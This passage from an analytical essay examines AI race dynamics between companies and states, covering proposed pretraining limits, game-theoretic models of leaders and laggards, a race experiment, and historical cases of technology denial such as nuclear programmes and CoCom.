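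Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and raising two problems. Each laboratory tests its models on its own code, so scores from different companies are not directly comparable. The score also reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan argued that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

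Kaplan also mentioned evaluators who work inside the laboratories, which would supply the outside check missing from OpenAI's proposal. The two companies therefore agree that some limit might be useful, but not on what to measure. Even so, both have now published figures that companies normally keep private. In *Racing to the Precipice*, better information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Companies that want an agreed limit need that information, so they accept this risk when they publish it in the hope of reaching an agreement.

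Neither proposal had slowed anyone by early December, but both were only days or weeks old, so it would be unfair to dismiss them for that. Still, they are much weaker evidence of what leaders do with a lead than OpenAI's two pauses.

### Competition at home and competition with China

Companies and politicians mention both rivalry among companies and rivalry with China, often together. Nolan reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and also a long-held belief that a pause would help China. A secure American lead should let the companies slow down if China is the main obstacle, but it changes little if the main obstacle is their rivalry with one another.

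The events of 2026 fit the second explanation better. Anthropic estimated that the United States was already at least several months ahead, and Parrack's figures for compute suggest that its margin was large enough for it to go slower. Yet the companies' proposals concentrate on stopping a cautious laboratory from falling behind its competitors, and the disadvantage OpenAI describes is competitive. OpenAI's immediate competitors for customers and investors are mostly American.

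Only a government could impose a limit on every company, and China still affects what the US government will do. Trump cited the American lead as a reason to carry on, treating it as something to protect rather than a margin to use for safety. The United States similarly kept building missiles after learning how few the Soviet Union had.

Advocates of a lead can reply that this is an argument for better domestic policy, and that a government willing to set limits could defend them more easily with China far behind. That is probably right, but the safety benefit of a maintained gap then depends on a second policy, which the United States had not adopted by December 2026, after four years of chip controls.

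Gan's figures suggest how much a lead could reduce the risk of catastrophe if Washington bound every company to a common rule. Without one, the companies finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk, however far behind China is. If the government accepts a delay of at most 12 months, the lower end of the lead that Anthropic wants, for fear of letting China overtake, the best common rule lowers the risk to 47%. With no such limit, the companies would take 51 months longer than in a race, and the risk would fall to 6%.

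## Whether a state that is behind takes more risks

The excluded state also has to decide how careful to be. If it is behind in AI, it might gamble on systems it does not understand, or it might do the opposite and stop trying. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward because conceding again would hardly matter, but a team that is five goals down has no reason to bother.

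Economists have known about the second pattern since the 1980s, when they modelled patent races. They called it the discouragement of laggards, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. But nobody in a patent race can cause a disaster that ruins every competitor. A model must include such a disaster to show when a laggard gives up and when it takes risks that endanger everyone.

### Deploying before the risks are understood

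*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which either prediction can come true. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give one of them a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which has the same small chance of rising by one in every period.

In every period each state also chooses whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands well. Deploying can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy at once, the one with the more powerful version acts first, or chance decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. At level 3 deploying always works, so the first state to reach that level wins.

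Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides. As before, e is enmity. It is always below 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A laggard gambles on a hurried attempt when its expected loss from the attempt is smaller than its expected loss from waiting. Let w be the chance that the attempt wins and d the chance that it causes a disaster. If the attempt ends the race, the laggard's expected loss is d/(w + d). If the laggard waits, it will probably lose the race, so its expected loss is nearly e. A laggard with no chance of winning never gambles, because d/(w + d) is then 1.

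This produces three kinds of race. If enmity is very low, neither state deploys anything until it fully understands the technology, and there is no disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much chance, the laggard waits while the leader may deploy its safer version. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys at once. Stafford and colleagues call such a state frustrated but capable. They prove the result for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and their numerical checks suggest it holds more widely.

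The third kind of race becomes less dangerous if the state that is behind catches up. At level 2, that state can deploy a version as powerful as its old one but much safer, because it now knows more than that version requires.

### The size of a designed gap

The change can be sharp under the values Stafford and colleagues use in one of their illustrations. A hurried attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a well-understood one. The most powerful version available at level 2 ends the race, in victory or disaster, in 25% of attempts. Each state has a 1% chance per period of gaining a level. The table applies the model's rules to five laggards, each one level behind a leader at level 2.

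| Laggard's chance of winning with one attempt | Enmity | Laggard's choice | Risk of disaster with the gap | Risk if the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | waits | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.9 | waits | 8% | 8% |
| 3% | 0.7 | waits | 7% | 7% |
| 3% | 0.9 | deploys | 41% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.95 | deploys | 47% | 8% |

In the fourth row, the state that is behind accepts an 11% chance of disaster for a 3% chance of victory. It does so because its expected loss is 0.79 if the attempt ends the race, compared with about 0.88 if it waits.

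Suppose chip controls reduce this laggard's chance from 3% to 1%. If nothing else changes, the laggard stops gambling and the risk falls from 41% to 8%. But if the controls also raise its enmity from 0.9 to 0.95, it keeps gambling and the risk rises to 47%. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, denial helps only if it widens the gap by more than it raises enmity, although in that model the follower's enmity matters because it makes the leader less careful.

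The leader could also reduce the laggard's incentive to take risks by holding back. In the fourth row, if the leader could bind itself not to deploy anything before level 3, the laggard would do better to wait as well. The risk of disaster would fall to about 3%, and both states would be better off. But once the laggard is waiting, the leader gains by deploying its fairly safe version. The laggard can foresee this, so the promise would need some means of enforcement.

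These jumps are artificially sudden because the model has only three knowledge levels and each state knows the odds exactly. A real government would not switch from patience to recklessness when its chances improved by two percentage points. The model's exact numbers are less credible than its general finding that a gap is most dangerous when it is large enough to frighten the state that is behind but small enough to leave it some hope.

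Stafford and colleagues do not convert their levels into months. For a rough idea of how quickly the chance of winning falls as a state drops further behind, we can borrow Gan's formula for the commercial prize among AI companies, in which a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. With two contestants, the one behind wins 29% of the time if it trails by one year, 14% if it trails by two, and 1% if it trails by five. Gaining a month adds about four-fifths as much to the chance of winning at one year behind as it would in a level race, about half as much at two years, and almost nothing at five.

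Being behind may matter more or less in a contest between states than in one between companies. Still, on these figures, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would not discourage China. China would be the frustrated but capable laggard, well behind but with a real chance.

Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that when a hostile laggard is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this too broadly, and think it may be better to reduce enmity by building institutions that encourage trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, the size of the gap also determines whether the two sides can agree to share technology.

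### Giving the laggard safety methods

Stafford and colleagues find that it can backfire when a leader shares its safety research to make the laggard safer without closing the gap. In one of their examples, enmity is only 0.3, and neither state deploys while one is behind as long as the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research brings that chance below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall danger rises. It falls again only if safety improves much further. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, as when people with better brakes sometimes drive faster.

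The problem is smaller when the laggard is more hostile. A very hostile laggard already deploys the most dangerous version it has, so making that version safer only reduces the danger. In the model, sharing safety research therefore does more good when the rival is reckless than when it is patient. The same reasoning supports Amodei's hope that Chinese laboratories will copy published safety methods, provided that those laboratories would have gone ahead anyway.

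### Not knowing who is ahead

The discussion so far has assumed that each state knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. It also adds luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, so that the better performer does not always win. A race is called decisive if a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory.

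If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety most. A weak state cannot see how far ahead its rival is, but it knows that it will probably need to take risks to win. If both capabilities are public, states cut corners when the gap between them is small and compete less when it is large.

Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on how decisive the race is. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, it is safer until a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65% chance of winning, and more dangerous beyond that point. The finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous therefore applies to races in which luck plays little part. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as they go on, because the remaining steps become clearer.

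They illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would feel too far behind to compete. But he kept the real force hidden, and the United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building faster. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its lead by launching Sputnik that same year, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

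Both cases fit the model's predictions about effort, since the United States hurried when it thought it was behind. But they provide little evidence about whether its missiles or rockets became more dangerous as a result. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the theory, so they cannot test it.

In the model, a coalition best discourages a rival by maintaining a gap that is both wide and easy to see. AI companies make the gap hard to see by keeping their strongest systems private for months. A rival that can see only released systems may think it is closer than it is and keep trying to catch up. If it suspects a large hidden lead, it may take more risks without knowing whether they could succeed.

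Poor information can also stop two rivals from slowing down when both would like to. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may go on until disaster strikes. The same happens, however quickly they learn, if each has too little trust that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may apply to the United States and China. If exclusion makes each government more secretive and less trusting, it would make both more likely to go on until disaster, even if neither liked taking risks.

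### Whether a laggard's haste endangers anyone else

Models differ on how much harm a reckless follower can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), danger depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger, however fast it races, until it overtakes the leader. In the cooperative outcome the model allows, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen point and then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up.

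If this is right, a lead works much as its advocates hope. The laggard's haste limits how long the leader can pause, but the leader alone determines the danger. This result assumes that both sides share safety knowledge, so that by the time the laggard reaches a given level of capability, research has made that level safer for everyone. An excluded state might not get that benefit. If the leader keeps its safety methods secret, or the excluded state has no chips to spare for applying them, the system that state builds this year could be as dangerous as the leader's equivalent was last year.

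Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a loser that can cause disasters, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, up to half of the total, whatever the states know about each other. This is partly because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful side. Each state also gains less from its own precautions when the other can cause a disaster anyway, so it takes fewer. If an autocracy minds disasters less than a democracy does, as Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, its carelessness leads a democratic rival to take less care than against another democracy.

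The laggard still takes more risks than the leader when the gap is wide. In the most decisive races, its safety level equals the leader's multiplied by 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard's safety level is at most a tenth of complete safety, even when the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe. Such a laggard would endanger everyone if it deployed its AI after losing.

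### The race experiment

These models assume that governments calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. About 44% of these were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and their average age was 28.

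Each participant played the part of a company racing another company for "technological supremacy". In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine. Participants could see their own and their rival's last move, position, earnings and accumulated risk. They earned the following amounts in each round, in experimental units worth two pence each:

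| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end also won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

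Two players who always played Safe could expect 59 units each. The results below cover choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected units each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically, differing by about 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice of gambles, to predict how often those people played Unsafe, but it did not.

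The 10% group, which was added later, played Unsafe more often than the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the groups took part at different times and differed in make-up. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for such characteristics, so the lower risk may not explain the difference.

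### Leaders and laggards in the experiment

The rival's last move predicted behaviour best. Participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. For a participant otherwise equally likely to choose either, that means a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

Position mattered less, and its effect was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the participant's first move. After a round in which the participant played Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

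Position also had almost no effect after a round in which the participant had played Safe and the rival Unsafe, even though a player loses ground only in such rounds. These participants responded mainly to the rival's last move, whether or not it had left them behind.

Winners played Unsafe more often than losers overall, largely because Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so this does not show that being ahead makes people reckless. The speed advantage also makes the effect of position hard to isolate, because a player's past choices both produce their position and predict their next choice. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their findings about position and rivals' moves are exploratory and do not establish causes.

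To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population of players that copy successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and loses, but is never exposed to a setback, which is the better outcome when the risk is high enough. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour only when the researchers allowed for a great deal of random variation, so it explains the general pattern rather than individual choices.

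### From a laboratory game to states

The experiment can show that people accept large risks in a race even when mutual caution would pay them much more, and that they respond to a rival's recklessness with their own. This is relevant to states because governments consist of people. Fernández Domingos and Han also review earlier tournament experiments, which found that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning.

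Several features of the game keep it from testing a maintained gap:

- Everyone started level. A player fell behind through the two players' own choices, and nobody withheld anything from anybody, so the game cannot show how people respond to denial.
- The gaps were small. A player could be at most two and a half steps behind after five rounds. If the rival then played Safe, that player could draw level in five more rounds, and the race had about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. Hardly anyone was in the hopeless position in which theory expects a laggard to give up.
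- A setback hurt only the winner. Participants could not endanger their rivals, while the main fear about AI is of accidents that harm everyone. Stafford and colleagues reach similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but they too let a laggard's attempt go wrong. In the experiment a player who stayed behind was perfectly safe.
- Losing cost a participant a £2 prize, and the rival was an anonymous stranger. The researchers did not vary how much people minded losing, which is the quantity that matters most in the models.

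A government has ministries, advisers and months to deliberate, which may make it calmer than a person with two minutes to decide, or may let a few officials hide the risks from everyone else. A better experiment would give one player a head start of random size, vary the penalty for losing, and let a failed gamble hurt both players. It would still be a game, but it could show how far behind people must be before they stop trying to catch up.

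### Hostility, distance and hope

In both theory and experiment, a competitor's general appetite for risk is a poor guide to what it will do in a race. In the experiment, participants' choices of gambles did not predict their play, and in the model of Stafford and colleagues, laggards gamble without any liking for risk. The leader's conduct is also important in both. A Safe move by the rival made a Safe reply more likely in the experiment, and in the model a leader that could promise to wait would persuade some laggards to wait too.

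The theory and the experiment do not establish that falling behind is dangerous in itself. In the theory, distance affects whether the laggard thinks it can win by rushing, and a wider gap can make it either bolder or more resigned. In the experiment, distance had a small effect in one situation and no effect or the opposite effect in others.

Hostility has the most predictable effect. In the models of both Stafford and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, more hostility never makes a race safer. It affects how much risk a laggard will accept, while the laggard's hope of winning determines whether any gamble is worth taking. A leading coalition can reduce that hope by widening the gap, but it would probably need a gap much longer than two years, and would have to widen it without making defeat look worse. Anything that makes losing less harmful, such as a credible end date for the denial,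 would give the laggard less reason to gamble, however far behind it is.

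## How states answered earlier technology denial

Since 1945 governments have refused technology to allies, former allies and enemies, and most of the larger targets eventually built at least a version of it themselves. Unlike Japan at Washington in 1922, none of them had accepted a lower rank by treaty. The table gives dates for seven cases.

| Target | What suppliers withheld | Denial | First success of its own | Interval |
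|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | atomic bomb research | August 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years 2 months |
| China | a sample bomb and its design data | June 1959 | October 1964 | 5 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | wide steel pipe for oil | November 1962 | 1963 | about a year or less |
| Soviet Union | advanced computers and chips | from 1950 | still behind in 1991 | none |
| India | power reactor technology | May 1974 | July 1983 | 9 years 2 months |
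| India | the most powerful supercomputers | 1987 | 1991 | about 4 years |
| India | know-how for a liquid-hydrogen rocket stage | July 1993 | January 2014 | 20 years 6 months |

The intervals overstate the delay that denial caused, because each project would have taken some time even with help.

### Britain after the Atomic Energy Act

During the Second World War, Britain merged its atomic project with the American one, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Few people in Congress knew of the agreement. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, barred Americans from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country, including Britain.

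British ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before the Act was passed, but the Act strengthened the case for a British bomb. At a meeting in October 1946, some ministers objected to the cost of an enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had just been dealing with his American counterpart, and one participant recalled that he answered, "We've got to have this thing over here whatever it costs." A secret committee of ministers approved work on the bomb itself in January 1947.

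About two dozen members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and the Act could not take away what they had learned. They could reconstruct much of the American design from memory, and one of them, William Penney, led the team that built the British bomb. They knew less about making plutonium, so British engineers developed their own air-cooled reactors, one of which caught fire in 1957.

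Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, four weeks before the United States exploded its first hydrogen device. Britain took another five years to match that. Congress then relaxed the Act, and in July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to share weapons information again. The United States no longer had a reason to keep secrets from a country that could already build the weapons, and the launch of Sputnik had made it keener to pool scientific work with allies. Britain soon gave up developing its own long-range missile and bought American ones. The exclusion of Britain, an ally, lasted 12 years and ended with Britain more dependent on the United States.

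### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China decided to build a bomb in 1955 and expected Soviet help. In October 1957, Moscow promised it a sample weapon and technical data. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance, reports that the Soviet Union also "loaned" China key parts for a uranium enrichment plant and for plutonium plants between 1958 and 1960, and trained Chinese technicians. One motive for the aid was fear of an American attack on the mainland after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis.

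In a letter of 20 June 1959, Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the promised sample or data. In the summer of 1960 it recalled all its experts from China, about 1,400 people across many industries. China gave the bomb project the code number 596, after the year and month of the letter. In 1961, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people, Chinese leaders argued over whether they could afford to continue. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said that China should build the weapon even if its people had to pawn their trousers.

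China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. The United States had taken more than seven years to go from one to the other.

The Soviet Union cut China off only after much of the equipment and training had arrived. China therefore both overcame denial and succeeded with foreign help, and Kroenig counts it among the assisted states. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, instead credits the quality of the nuclear programme's management. The Chinese Communist Party still ran big science on the Soviet model, and the work went well when officials could keep Mao from interfering.

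### The Soviet bloc under CoCom

CoCom, which operated from 1950 until March 1994, was the longest attempt by one bloc to maintain a gap over another. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history, Michael Mastanduno distinguishes two policies its members pursued. Economic warfare withholds almost anything useful to weaken a rival's whole economy, while a strategic embargo withholds only goods that would directly help the rival's armed forces. Washington persuaded its allies to join economic warfare during the Korean War, but the Europeans wanted to trade, and in 1954 the members sharply cut the list of banned goods. Mastanduno finds that the narrower embargo lasted because the allies accepted its purpose. It weakened in the 1970s, when the United States itself was requesting many exceptions.

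In November 1962, at American urging, NATO tried a broader measure outside CoCom by asking its members to stop selling the Soviet Union the wide steel pipe it needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West German firms had to cancel large contracts. In 1963 a factory in Chelyabinsk rolled the first Soviet pipe of that width, and its workers wrote a rude message to the West German chancellor on it. The pipeline opened about a year late, and NATO dropped the ban in 1966.

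The Soviet Union took a different approach to computers. Its engineers had designed capable machines of their own, but in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The copies began to appear in 1972. This gave Soviet users a large stock of Western software for free, but it also kept Soviet industry working on designs that IBM had already replaced.

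In 1985 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. If performance doubles every two years, a ten-year lag leaves the follower with about a thirtieth of the leader's performance, and a six-year lag leaves it with an eighth. American intelligence attributed the improvement largely to theft and smuggling. Between 1981 and 1984, for example, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold a Leningrad shipyard machine tools and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers.

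Demonstrating a device was also much easier than mass-producing it. In September 1988 East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip, after spending billions of marks on microelectronics. Japanese firms had been selling such chips for a couple of years. East Germany never made its chip in quantity or at a competitive price.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Soviet industry had trouble absorbing foreign technology even when Western companies supplied it willingly. In 1966 Fiat agreed to help build an entire car factory on the Volga, but the cars it produced fell further and further behind Western models. Central planning rewarded factories for output and punished them when new methods disrupted production. CoCom probably widened a gap that would have existed anyway. Despite its lag in computing, the Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons during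 the same years.

### India after 1974

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This time the denial came after the test, when Canada stopped its nuclear aid and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common limits to nuclear sales. The group did not exempt India from its rules until 2008.

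India completed a power reactor that Canada had left unfinished in Rajasthan, and in July 1983 it started up a reactor near Madras that it had built without a foreign partner. Its nuclear industry survived, but grew slowly and had long shortages of uranium and heavy water. Denying India technology also did not make it give up the option of nuclear weapons, and it tested bombs again in 1998.

India's response to the denial of supercomputers was quicker. In the 1980s it wanted American Cray machines for weather forecasting and research, but Washington feared that it would use them to design weapons and missiles. In 1987 Washington approved a less powerful model than India had asked for, with conditions on its use, and blocked a second machine for a research institute in Bangalore. India founded an agency in 1988, gave it three years, and had a supercomputer called PARAM in 1991. The agency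 linked many ordinary processors, made by the British firm Inmos, to work in parallel, so it did not have to invent a fast one. Washington had withheld the finished machine but not the parts, and computer design was already moving towards parallel machines.

In 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, together with the know-how to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are stored at very low temperatures, and they let a rocket lift heavier satellites. The United States called the deal a breach of rules against spreading missile technology, although such rockets are poorly suited for use as missiles because they need hours of fuelling just before launch. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies. Russia gave in to the pressure in July 1993, and it later sold India seven finished cryogenic stages without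 the know-how.

India flew a rocket with a Russian stage in 2001. India's own stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than 20 years after the denial. The supply of finished Russian stages may have reduced the urgency. But the work also depended on welding, sealing and pumping at temperatures low enough to make ordinary materials brittle, and engineers learn these skills mostly by practice or by watching someone else. Indian engineers had learned an easier technology that way, working in France on the Viking rocket engine under a 1974 agreement, and India test-fired its own version in 1985.

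### How much help speeds up a programme

Single cases cannot separate the effect of denial from the effects of a country's wealth, fears and skills. Kroenig tried to separate them using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a state as having received sensitive assistance if a capable supplier helped it design or build nuclear weapons, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that could make such material. He did not count ordinary power reactors or scientific exchanges.

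Of the twelve states that received this help, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, or 25%, compared with six of the other 144, or about 4%. But the assisted states also tended to be more industrialised and to have more dangerous neighbours, so Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year.

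| | All 156 states | 18 states with a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | +711% | +338% |
| Industrial capacity | +2,986% | +2,546% |
| One more point on a 20-point scale of democracy | +12% | +12% |

An increase of 711% means help makes the yearly chance about eight times as high. The estimate is very imprecise because there are so few nuclear states. Kroenig's reported standard errors imply a 95% range from about 2 times to 28 times for all states, and from barely above 1 to 17 times for those with a programme. When Kroenig compared each assisted case with a similar unassisted one, the effect rose to more than 1,200%. Dropping China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change the main result.

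A proven design from a supplier lets scientists skip stages and costs less than developing one. The supplier's staff can also pass on skills that aren't written down, as Chinese technicians did when they stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was running. With this help, the recipient spends less time under foreign pressure to stop.

Suppliers prefer states that share an enemy with them, and such states may be unusually determined to get the bomb. Comparing similar cases corrects for rivalries and income but not for determination, which nobody has measured. The classification of some states is also debatable. Egypt appears in the data as a recipient of French help in 1980, but in the discussion as a state that failed because it could not find a substantial supplier.

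In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) extends the argument to civilian technology, using more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the claim in a published exchange, *Correspondence*.

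Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civilian programmes add technical capacity but thinks political constraints largely offset this. A country with a civilian programme is under closer watch, so others are more likely to detect a secret military one. It also has more to lose if suppliers cut it off. Sharing technology can therefore give the supplier leverage over the recipient that it would not have if it refused outright.

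### Why supply controls did little to stop centrifuges

In Kroenig's results, industrial capacity matters even more than foreign help. A state counts as having this capacity if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Far more countries met this threshold in 2000 than in 1950, and suppliers could do little to prevent that. Denying states a technology that does not advance should therefore become less effective as those states industrialize.

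The gas centrifuge is the best test of this. It is a cylinder that spins at about the speed of sound to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs from the more common one. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes how Washington opposed Brazil's attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954 and agreed with its allies in 1960 to keep the technology secret. In a declassified report from that period, published by the National Security Archive, the contractor Union Carbide judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant for a few weapons, though it would need help from others with more experience to do so quickly.

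Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, tested that judgement against later events. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now muster. Kemp concludes that technology was a real barrier at first but ceased to be one during the 1970s and 1980s, and that existing controls would not have stopped the historical programmes.

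Brazil fits the pattern, since it announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium in its own centrifuges. But this came 33 years after the refusal, and Brazil had not worked on the problem continuously. Kemp's cases show that a country can develop a centrifuge without foreign help, but they don't show that denial causes no delay.

His explanation also limits where the lesson applies. The machines needed for a bomb have stayed much the same for half a century while countries' own abilities have grown, so a state that reaches the technical level of 1960 has everything it needs. Computers, by contrast, improved so quickly under CoCom that by the time the Soviet Union had copied one, the leading machine was several times faster. Controls may therefore keep a country behind in a technology that keeps improving, even if they fail to stop it from reaching a fixed level. Advanced AI chips keep improving,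 but a given level of dangerous AI capability may be a fixed goal.

### Why later nuclear programmes took longer

Newer nuclear weapons programmes were slower than older ones, though they should have been faster if bomb technology has become easier to master. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans lists 17 states that launched a dedicated effort to get the bomb, using an existing data set with a few corrections. He times each project from the decision to pursue the bomb until the first successful test, the first working weapon or the end of the effort.

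| Projects launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

If the starting date made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The average of 17 years is much less certain because it is based on only three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). Iran's outcome was still undecided when Hymans wrote, and he warns that all such lists are unreliable.

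Hymans blames poor management for the slowdown in nuclear projects and gives export controls only part of the credit. These projects need large numbers of scientists who cooperate, admit mistakes and take initiative, but leaders of states with weak institutions tend to bully them. Western governments did not seriously enforce export controls until the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Money was not decisive either, since famine-stricken China succeeded while oil-rich Libya and Iraq failed.

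In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head thought it would take two years, but he was frightened and said one, and he was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

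A Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of Hymans's book notes that this explanation rests on four case studies. Knowing whether a programme worked also makes it hard to judge its management fairly. But Kemp, who otherwise thinks technology no longer stops anyone, makes an exception for Libya and possibly Iraq, and suggests that technical barriers make such internal weaknesses worse. Denial may thus do most harm to states that would struggle anyway, because badly run programmes waste years on the substitutes that well-run ones manage to find.

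Hymans also warns that outsiders can restore a rival's morale. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981, while Saddam was holding leading nuclear scientists in jail. The attack awakened the scientists' national pride, and Saddam released the best of them to lead a dedicated weapons project. Air strikes are much harsher than export controls, but China's project 596 suggests that a broken promise of technology can also become a rallying point, though the name does not prove that anyone worked harder because of it.

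### Programmes that never began

All these counts omit states that considered building a bomb and decided against it. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American policy had most of its effect on those states. In the second half of the 1970s, Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states pursuing the bomb much more likely, which gave governments that depended on American trade, aid or troops good reason not to start.

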